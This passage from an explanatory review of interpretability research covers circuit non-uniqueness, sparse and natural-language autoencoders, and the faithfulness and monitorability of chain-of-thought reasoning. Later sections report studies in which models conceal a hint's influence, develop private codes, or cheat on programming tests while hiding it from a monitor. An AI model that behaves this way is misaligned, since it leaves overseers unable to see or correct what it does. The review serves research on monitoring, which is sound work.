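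Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which learn many tasks and may have less spare capacity for alternatives. But large models are also much wider, which tends to increase the number of explanations, and we can't tell from experiments on networks with a dozen neurons which effect is stronger.

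Méloux and colleagues came closest to a larger test with a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They separated out its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits in them. If the rest of the network contains even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. They accept that language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

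### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that looking inside a network doesn't give one true account. An engineer may only want to predict when the network will fail, or to change what it does, and two incompatible circuits could both help her do that. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

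That reply works less well for a regulator who asks whether a bank's network used a proxy for race in a decision. If one valid circuit contains the proxy and another doesn't, the bank could choose which to show her. She can accept several valid circuits only if they all contain the proxy or all omit it.

Even the obvious rule for getting a unique explanation, preferring the smallest circuit, did not single one out in the experiments. It also seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account because it has one extra neuron. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover the whole network, so that anyone who leaves a component out has to show that it makes no difference. They also suggest testing each explanation against several independent criteria, but they haven't shown that either proposal would leave only one explanation.

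### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A method can also find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis indicated brain activity related to the task because it made many statistical comparisons without correcting for false positives.

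The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. The paper's example is an untrained copy of BERT, a language model, which processes 300 sentences from film reviews. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, could predict to some extent whether a review was positive. A random network still passes on traces of the words it receives, so a probe can detect "wonderful" even though the network has learned nothing. The probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Other researchers have also extracted plausible circuits and internal features from random networks.

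Researchers can easily address this problem by running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and seeing whether the trained one stands out. If it scores higher than all 20 of 20 random versions, the p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

An explanation can beat a random network and still not be the only one that fits. *Dead Salmons* gives two reasons why several may fit. Sometimes the evidence is too weak to separate them, and allowing only simpler kinds of explanation helps. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour alone. An engineer who deletes one may see no change, because another takes over, and wrongly conclude that the deleted part had no role. She needs more targeted interventions in such cases.

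The paper's general proposal is to treat an explanation e as a small model that answers questions about the network. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The researcher has to state which questions count, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how D works. The explanation is unique if only one of those allowed has the lowest error. Asking fewer questions can't help with this, since every explanation that answers the long list perfectly also answers the short list perfectly. If several explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting the whole set, much as Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting ties between input features. It exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses, not to test them.

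### Sparse autoencoders

Another difficulty with language models is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of activations. The term *internal feature* avoids confusion with features of the input, such as income and the debt ratio.

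A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few internal features from a long list. If h is the vector of activations at one point in the network, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Each number in z gives the strength of one internal feature, and σ keeps these strengths from being negative. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one internal feature, so ĥ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild h. In the basic version, training minimises

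‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the strengths in z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, so that a person has fewer internal features to read for each input.

Increasing the penalty α can make the description shorter but less exact. Suppose h contains two internal features with directions at right angles, one at strength 3 and a fainter one at strength 0.5. For a feature of true strength s, the best z minimises (s − z)² + αz, which gives z = s − α/2, or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.2, the autoencoder gives strengths of 2.9 and 0.4, and the squared error is 0.02. With α = 1, it gives 2.5 and 0, so the description omits the fainter feature, and the squared error rises to 0.5. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. Lowering that number has a similar effect.

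Training for sparsity can also make features harder to interpret. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this with four artificial features and an autoencoder that has room for exactly four. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but not when one occurred only together with another. The same thing can happen with the word "short", which has the features "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'". Activating both features incurs a larger sparsity penalty than activating one, so the autoencoder can learn a single direction for "short" that already includes the S. It still reconstructs the input perfectly, but its "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short".

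*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of an autoencoder that learns one feature for India and another for Asia except India. This matters for monitoring. Suppose the bank has a language model that reads applicants' letters, and its engineers watch an "illness" feature to see whether health affects the result. If a "cancer" feature has absorbed part of the illness feature, the illness feature could stay off for letters about cancer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related failure, in which a general punctuation feature splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general.

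### The same network, a different list

The list of internal features also depends on the random seed used to train the autoencoder, the tool that describes the network. In the previous section, the input feature that came first could change because the bank's model was retrained. Here the list can change even though the network stays the same.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other autoencoder pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions). The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000 features. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings,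 so a single run misses some features that people could interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the network uses.

A larger experiment makes this look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The result is compatible with the lower figures because the models and autoencoders were different, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that longer lists of features overlap less.

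Individually, the unstable features mattered little. They responded mostly to surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's next-word predictions. This held even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Although the individual unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time.

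A claim about the region an unstable feature belongs to is therefore much safer than a claim about the feature itself, which may depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across runs. These were more stable than ordinary autoencoders and reconstructed the activations almost as well.

### Networks with few connections

Engineers add a sparse autoencoder to a network that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at the AI company OpenAI instead made the network itself easier to trace. They trained small *transformers*, the kind of network behind modern language models, on Python code, and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then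 had just a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* networks that predicted code equally well overall.

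The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps. First, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Then an *attention head*, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines which mark the model writes.

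Another circuit, which closes lists of numbers in square brackets, provides better evidence that such accounts are right. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If that is correct, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. Predicting an error on inputs outside the original task is a harder test of an explanation than reproducing outputs the researchers already had.

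Gao and colleagues also reversed the usual circuit test by removing only the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance fell sharply. This rules out a completely separate backup circuit that could do the task alone, but not several overlapping circuits or several interpretations of the same neurons, which Méloux and colleagues found in large numbers.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the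 most capable dense ones. They also took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, even though they had picked those three because they looked simple.

Later work on the same kind of model supports the claim that sparsity helps. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights have their own meaning, far more than in dense networks.

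A sparse model might also help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one and linked their activations with simple translators called *bridges*. When they changed the value for "double quotation mark" in a sparse model and carried the change across to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

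### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a method that describes activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation vector h into a few short paragraphs. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction ĥ close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

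1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. For three of Anthropic's Claude models the scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. The researchers therefore first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the original text, and they penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

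In one test, the researchers edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, which suggests that the score doesn't depend on the exact wording.

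The method also led researchers to a problem they could confirm independently. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, even when nothing in the question suggested Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

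But many individual claims in the descriptions are false. According to the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the claims about Claude Opus 4.6 that could be checked against the text were right 64% of the time for general themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, especially ones that recur over neighbouring words, and confirming anything important by another method.

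### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, criticize the training objective itself. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. The phrase "the man in the doctor's coat" can likewise pick out the right person in a crowd even if he is a butcher. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example by Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. His method's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he took this mostly as a sign that the training had worked, not that the descriptions were good.

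Šekrst and Geld also apply the point to the editing experiments. In one, the prompt's instructions rewarded even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. This shows that the activation affects the choice, but the same edit might work whether the activation represents a belief about the reward, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

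Two experiments on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggest that the gap between identifying and describing is wide in practice. The Alignment Forum post reports that an autoencoder whose training started from deliberately false summaries scored 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of one trained normally, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. As the normal autoencoder's reconstructions improved during training, the share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6%. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on the part of the description about the last word.

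In the other experiment, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced individual claims in the descriptions with false alternatives and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the general subject of the text seems to affect the score far more than the facts stated about it.

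Dingeto also trained autoencoders on artificial stories, where the correct description is known exactly. In all five standard runs, the two copies developed private codes, in which false statements served as signals to the reconstructor. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of these signals. The paraphrasing test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used could miss such a code, because a careful paraphrase of a false statement repeats the falsehood. These results don't show that the Claude autoencoders contain codes, but swapping in an independent reconstructor would be a better test for them than paraphrasing.

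### Rewarding true descriptions

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides the best evidence that the descriptions contain real information. Bazzani and Mossing asked the model Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. It was nearly always more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions had brought out information that the model represented but could not report when asked.

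They also found that better reconstruction doesn't always mean more useful descriptions. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps of training. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Neither more training nor any of their changes to the method made the descriptions better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

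In one change, the researchers rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, using another language model as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, which helped them avoid false claims. Doing it only for the last 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere, apart from lower sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations. But a judge can only check claims about the text. Nobody has a comparable answer key for claims about the model's own computation, which auditors most want to verify.

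Dingeto's solution is to change the model being explained. During training, he added simple predictors that force the model to keep chosen facts in a form that a probe can read. In the artificial stories, new autoencoders then described those facts correctly, the private codes disappeared, and the model predicted almost as well as before. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, a probe could read the chosen content reliably, but the descriptions of it were correct only about 45% of the time. An auditor could use the probe to catch false descriptions of that content. But the developer has to decide in advance which facts to protect, and nobody investigating the Russian answers would have thought to include the user's native language.

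## Is a readable chain of thought also faithful and monitorable?

A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. This seems to make probes and autoencoders unnecessary, because the reasoning is already in ordinary language. Suppose the bank has such a model read applicants' letters and recommend decisions. An engineer who wonders why it recommended a rejection can read what it wrote first. How much she learns depends on three properties of the text:

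- **Legibility.** How easily a reader, human or model, can follow it.
- **Faithfulness.** How far it matches what the model actually computes.
- **Monitorability.** How well an observer can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from it.

Suppose an applicant's letter mentions her cancer treatment, and the model writes that the bank should reject her because her debt ratio of 45% is too high. This explanation is readable, but if the model usually recommends approval at 45% and her illness made the difference, it is unfaithful. A monitor checking for the use of health information would also miss that her illness affected the recommendation. If the model had added that she may be too ill to work, the monitor would have caught this, even if the rest of the text described the computation badly. A chain of thought can therefore be monitorable for one purpose without being faithful as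 a whole.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which legible text can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the text acknowledges it. Writing the text may also help the model compute the answer even though the text doesn't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by cutting or altering the text to see whether performance changes. Finally, the text may contain a hidden code, which researchers test for by paraphrasing the text.

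### Short texts and thorough texts

Legibility depends on the reader, and a monitor may be much less capable than the model it checks. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) therefore uses weak language models as readers. Its dataset contains 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

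Their main measure, *transfer utility*, tests whether a weaker model can finish the task from part of the text:

1. They cut a chain of thought off at many points, from near the beginning to the very end.
2. They give each partial text to a weak model, along with the problem, and let it continue.
3. They record whether it reaches the right answer.
4. They average the results over all the cut-off points, problems and weak models.

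Transfer utility is the share of correct answers the weak model gives after seeing the first x% of the steps, averaged over all values of x. With cut-offs at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, a text that lets the weak model answer correctly from the halfway point onwards scores 75%, while one that helps only when complete scores 25%.

A text that stated the answer in its first line would also score well. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a measure of how evenly the useful information is spread, based on when the weak model first succeeds. They combined these two with three older measures of legibility: how short the text is, how little it repeats itself and how rarely it backtracks. This table gives the ranks of four of the 12 models, where 1 is best.

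| Model | Accuracy | Shortness | Little repetition | Little backtracking | Transfer utility | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th on transfer utility. No model was in the top three on all five measures, though Gemma-3-12B was in the top three on every measure except transfer utility. Its chains of thought averaged 686 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models process, compared with 5,716 for OpenReasoning-32B. A concise text from a strong model can still be hard for a weak reader to follow, because the model can skip steps that the reader needs.

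Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility, but this is a tendency rather than a rule. The correlation between transfer utility and accuracy was only −0.39, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate model, ranked first for transfer utility. Length had a stronger correlation, at 0.68, but the ranking stayed broadly similar after they adjusted for it.

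They also tested whether legible reasoning is easier to check, by having weak monitors judge whether each solution was correct. In mathematics, alarms were more reliable when transfer utility was higher. For one monitor, the rank correlation between transfer utility and the share of justified alarms was 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for natural errors. On science questions, the relationship disappeared once they controlled for length. Even when an argument about chemistry is clear, a weak monitor may be unable to tell whether its facts are true.

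Legibility therefore helps monitoring when the reader can check each step from the text alone. Roytburg and colleagues used only language models as readers, so human readers might rank the 12 models differently.

### Which steps mattered?

A reader who follows every step may still not know which ones led to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a step as

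P(answer | text up to and including the step) − P(answer | text before the step),

where "answer" means the final answer the model originally gave. To estimate each probability, they restart the model from that point 50 times and count how often it reaches the same answer.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It then found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two self-checks look equally important from their wording alone.

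Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the important steps by reading. They counted a step as important if it very likely changed the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, only about 2% of steps qualified. They scored each model on how well it ranked those steps above the rest. Random guessing scores about 0.02. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because the researchers had only estimated which steps were important. They put the realistic ceiling at roughly 0.5 to 0.65.

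The best untrained judge scored one-ninth of the ceiling on problems from the main datasets and one-sixth of it on a separate set. Training the judges for the task helped, but mostly when the final answer was wrong. Trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on wrong answers in the main datasets, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct answers across the two sets. Even the higher scores may overstate their ability, because the important step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

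Du and colleagues accept that a step can be logically necessary and still score zero on this measure of importance. Suppose the bank's model has to add up an applicant's debts and always does so correctly. The recommendation depends on the sum, but the step containing it has zero importance because restarting the model just before that step gives the same result.

The same limit applies to one of their broader conclusions. When a small model was switched to its "thinking" mode, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But every restart lets the model reason again, so the result shows only that it reliably reaches the right answer, not that it could do so without writing out its reasoning.

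Their test with hints is more worrying. They gave a small model 100 stories whose narrators most readers thought had behaved badly, and added a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong. The model said the narrator was not in the wrong 95% of the time with the hint, compared with 37% without it. The share of chains of thought with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15% when the hint was added. The usual test counts a response as faithful if it follows the hint and mentions it, so a response could pass even if none of its reasoning affected the answer. The mention could still be true and help a monitor detect the hint's influence.

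Google DeepMind's alignment team argues in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that unfaithful reasoning is mostly a problem on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text to answer correctly. On a hard task, the model has to write its reasoning down, so the text should be informative. The same argument is central to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes. The argument is good as long as the dangerous tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing, and that threshold can move as models improve.

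### What happens when the text gets shorter

Long chains of thought take time and money to produce, so developers train models to write shorter ones. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined how this training affects the text. They trained three small open models with three methods: cutting off anything over a fixed length, stating a target length in the prompt, and rewarding a response for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. They tested the second method at three target lengths, making 15 settings across the three models.

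They measured faithfulness by whether the text helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, another model sees a patient's records, the original model's answer on whether the patient has diabetes, and possibly its chain of thought. It then predicts the original model's answer for a second, similar patient. The *normalized simulatability gain* is

NSG = (a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without),

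where a_with and a_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the chain of thought. If the text raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%.

Inconsistent answers limit this score. If a model answers yes to the same question 60% of the time and no otherwise, nobody can predict its answer with more than 60% accuracy, however good the explanation is. To find the ceiling, Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and calculated how well a predictor would do by always guessing the most common one. Before the extra training, the three models had gains of 30% to 38%, compared with ceilings of 64% to 73%.

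Shortening the reasoning significantly lowered the gain in 11 of the 15 settings. The main cause was inconsistency. Across the settings, changes in the gain had a rank correlation of 0.87 with changes in consistency, but only 0.46 with changes in length. In one setting, the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1% even though the text became 65% shorter.

The diabetes task shows how this happens. One model originally output "yes" for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and "no" for 99% of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its text. After training, it output "yes" for 91% of the diabetic group, about half of those with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels, but its text still gave glucose as the main risk factor. The gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

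Whether this counts as a loss of faithfulness is debatable. The text may still name the factor that most influences the model's answers, but the model no longer follows that factor reliably, so the explanation is less useful for predicting the next answer. To fix this, a developer would need to make the answers more consistent, because longer explanations would not help.

Some of the loss did come from the text, mainly where two similar cases received different answers. In one pair, the patients differed only in genetic risk. The original model's text for the first patient dismissed genetic risk and identified glucose as the main factor, but the model changed its answer for the second patient. All three predictors relied on the text and guessed wrong. Texts like this already reduced accuracy slightly in such cases before the training, and the training made them worse in 10 of the 15 settings.

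Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability with a test from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). They add something to the question that may influence the answer, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought has to decide whether the addition influenced the answer. The score is roughly the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 90% scores 0.81, and one that flags every answer scores zero because it clears none.

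Shortening the chain of thought mostly preserved monitorability. When the added information was about the user's own views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original, even with text up to 70% shorter. In medical questions with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer, most models lost 0.1 or less. The exception was the shortest target length, where all three models lost more than 0.2. The loss depended more on how much the text was shortened than on its final length.

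The severely shortened texts failed in two ways. One model often stopped mentioning the remark. Among the cases where it gave the suggested answer, the share in which the monitor judged that it had ignored the remark rose from 6% to 40%. Another model still mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, so the remark no longer looked like the reason for the answer. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

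The two results plausibly differ because a model can admit to an outside influence in one sentence but may need many more to explain how it would treat other patients. The experiments tested small models answering single questions, so they don't show what happens when a model uses software tools for long tasks.

All three methods reward or limit only the length of the text. Rewarding or penalising its content in training can make the text less informative, because a model can learn to change its wording without changing its behaviour.

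### The user's copy and the developer's copy

These experiments used models that anyone can download, so the researchers could read everything the models wrote. Users of the leading commercial models usually can't read the full reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because the developers provide only summaries of the models' reasoning.

Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the raw text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The developer can still give its own monitors the raw text, so readers and monitors can see different versions of the same reasoning.

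The summary may well be easier to read than the raw reasoning. In a report on misbehaviour by AI agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside extracts from the raw reasoning, presumably because the extracts were hard to follow. But a summary can leave out important details. If the bank's model wrote that the applicant might be too ill to work, and the summary mentioned only her debts, the developer's monitor could catch the problem but the bank's engineer could not. The engineer couldn't tell whether the illness was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary.

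For the same reason, a study of summaries measures the model and the summarising process together. Researchers therefore need to test the raw text to find out how well the developer can monitor it, and the summaries to find out how much a user can learn from them.

Some outside evaluators can read raw chains of thought. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, received them from several developers under agreed terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research could see GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. Apollo could not see the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with a still older model.

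### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported a substantial decrease in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought. The company tests this by having another model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra did. The questions cover whether a hint affected Astra's answer, which steps Astra took, and properties of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a programming task. OpenAI gives the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and answers, or everything.

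When nobody had instructed Astra to hide anything, the results compared with GPT-5.6 Sol were mixed:

- Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse at most lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer texts.
- Monitors that saw everything also did worse at most lengths.
- Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chain of thought was more often empty, almost empty, or short and missing the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

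In two tests, Astra's chain of thought did not disclose what had influenced its answers. One test used health questions that included the patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than the older model's did, so part of the information had moved from the reasoning to the answer, where users can also see it.

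Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. This weakens the argument that a model has to reveal its reasoning on hard tasks, because fewer tasks are hard enough to require written reasoning. Press reports suggested that Astra has a "looped" design that lets it reason more internally, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

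OpenAI still considered Astra safe to release because its tests found that the model respects safety and security limits better than its predecessor. For example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But some of that drop could reflect misbehaviour the monitoring missed, since monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra in the monitorability tests.

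Google DeepMind gave a milder warning about Gemini 4 Argon. Davies and Bearman quote the model's safety report, which calls its monitorability "more challenging compared to past models" but describes its chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic has raised similar concerns, especially about its most powerful models. Its audits still find unfaithful reasoning, although its internal evaluations show improvement in more powerful models.

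These reports can't show which company's models are easiest to monitor, because each company uses its own tasks, definitions and scores. Davies and Bearman also found that none of the three publishes a set of tests covering all the main kinds of unfaithfulness.

Besides calling for publication, Korbak and colleagues had asked developers in their position paper to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, as the news site TNW (2026) reported after Astra's release. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is also investigating alternatives, such as monitoring activations, and training methods that encourage monitorability.

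### Training a model to be monitorable

Some evidence suggests that such training can work. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a chain of thought for containing information about the output that follows it. Formally, they increase the *conditional mutual information* between the two, which is how much reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

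To estimate this, they have the model answer the same prompt several times. Apart from an adjustment for the length of the output, the score for one response is

log P(output | prompt, its own chain of thought) − log (average of P(output | prompt, each chain of thought)).

Suppose the bank's model writes two chains of thought about the same letter and recommends rejection after the first. If the probability of recommending rejection is 90% after the first chain and 10% after the second, the average is 50% and the score is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability is 90% after both, the score is zero, because it makes no difference which chain the model wrote.

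The method gives no extra reward to texts already among the most informative quarter, so training concentrates on the others. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given text, which discourages it from developing a private code. No monitor takes part in training, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor would miss.

If a model gives exactly the same output every time, as it perhaps should in a clear case, no chain of thought can score above zero. Training on this score could therefore, in principle, favour inconsistency, which was the main reason for the lower simulatability in the experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues. Anwar and colleagues report that accuracy stayed about the same or improved on two test sets, which suggests that any such effect was limited.

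In their first experiment, they shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B and then tried to repair its monitorability, which another model rated from 0 to 4 by how complete and readable the text was. A text could therefore score well without being faithful. On difficult science questions, shortening lowered the rating only from 3.79 to 3.48, and the repair recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss. Rewarding longer text was competitive with their method in this experiment.

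A second experiment provides stronger evidence because it measured detection directly. Anwar and colleagues started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide this from a monitor. After their training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When they instead rewarded longer text until it was about as long as the text their training produced, the monitor caught just 3.9%.

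The model also cheated less often, in 27% of cases instead of 86%. Much of the benefit therefore came from better behaviour, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. In this experiment, the text influenced the final program more after training and described it more accurately, which suggests that faithfulness improved too.

The evidence is weaker on the measure that Du and colleagues developed. For the shortened GPT-OSS-120B, the share of chains of thought with at least one important passage rose from 37.4% to at most 41.9%, and the margins of error overlap so much that the rise could be due to chance.

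Anwar and colleagues say more work is needed to establish whether the gains persist under continued training or attempts at evasion, particularly as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. Their experiments used open models of up to about 120 billion parameters and did not include Astra, whose short or empty chains of thought would be a harder test.

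## Do people decide better when they are shown more?

Suppose a loan officer at the bank sees the model's recommendation and then makes the decision herself. The bank could show her only the recommendation, add a confidence figure or a short reason, or lay out the whole model. An explanation can be faithful and still not help her decide, and Roytburg and colleagues' tests of legibility used weaker language models as readers, not people. Finding out what helps her takes experiments on people, which measure four different outcomes:

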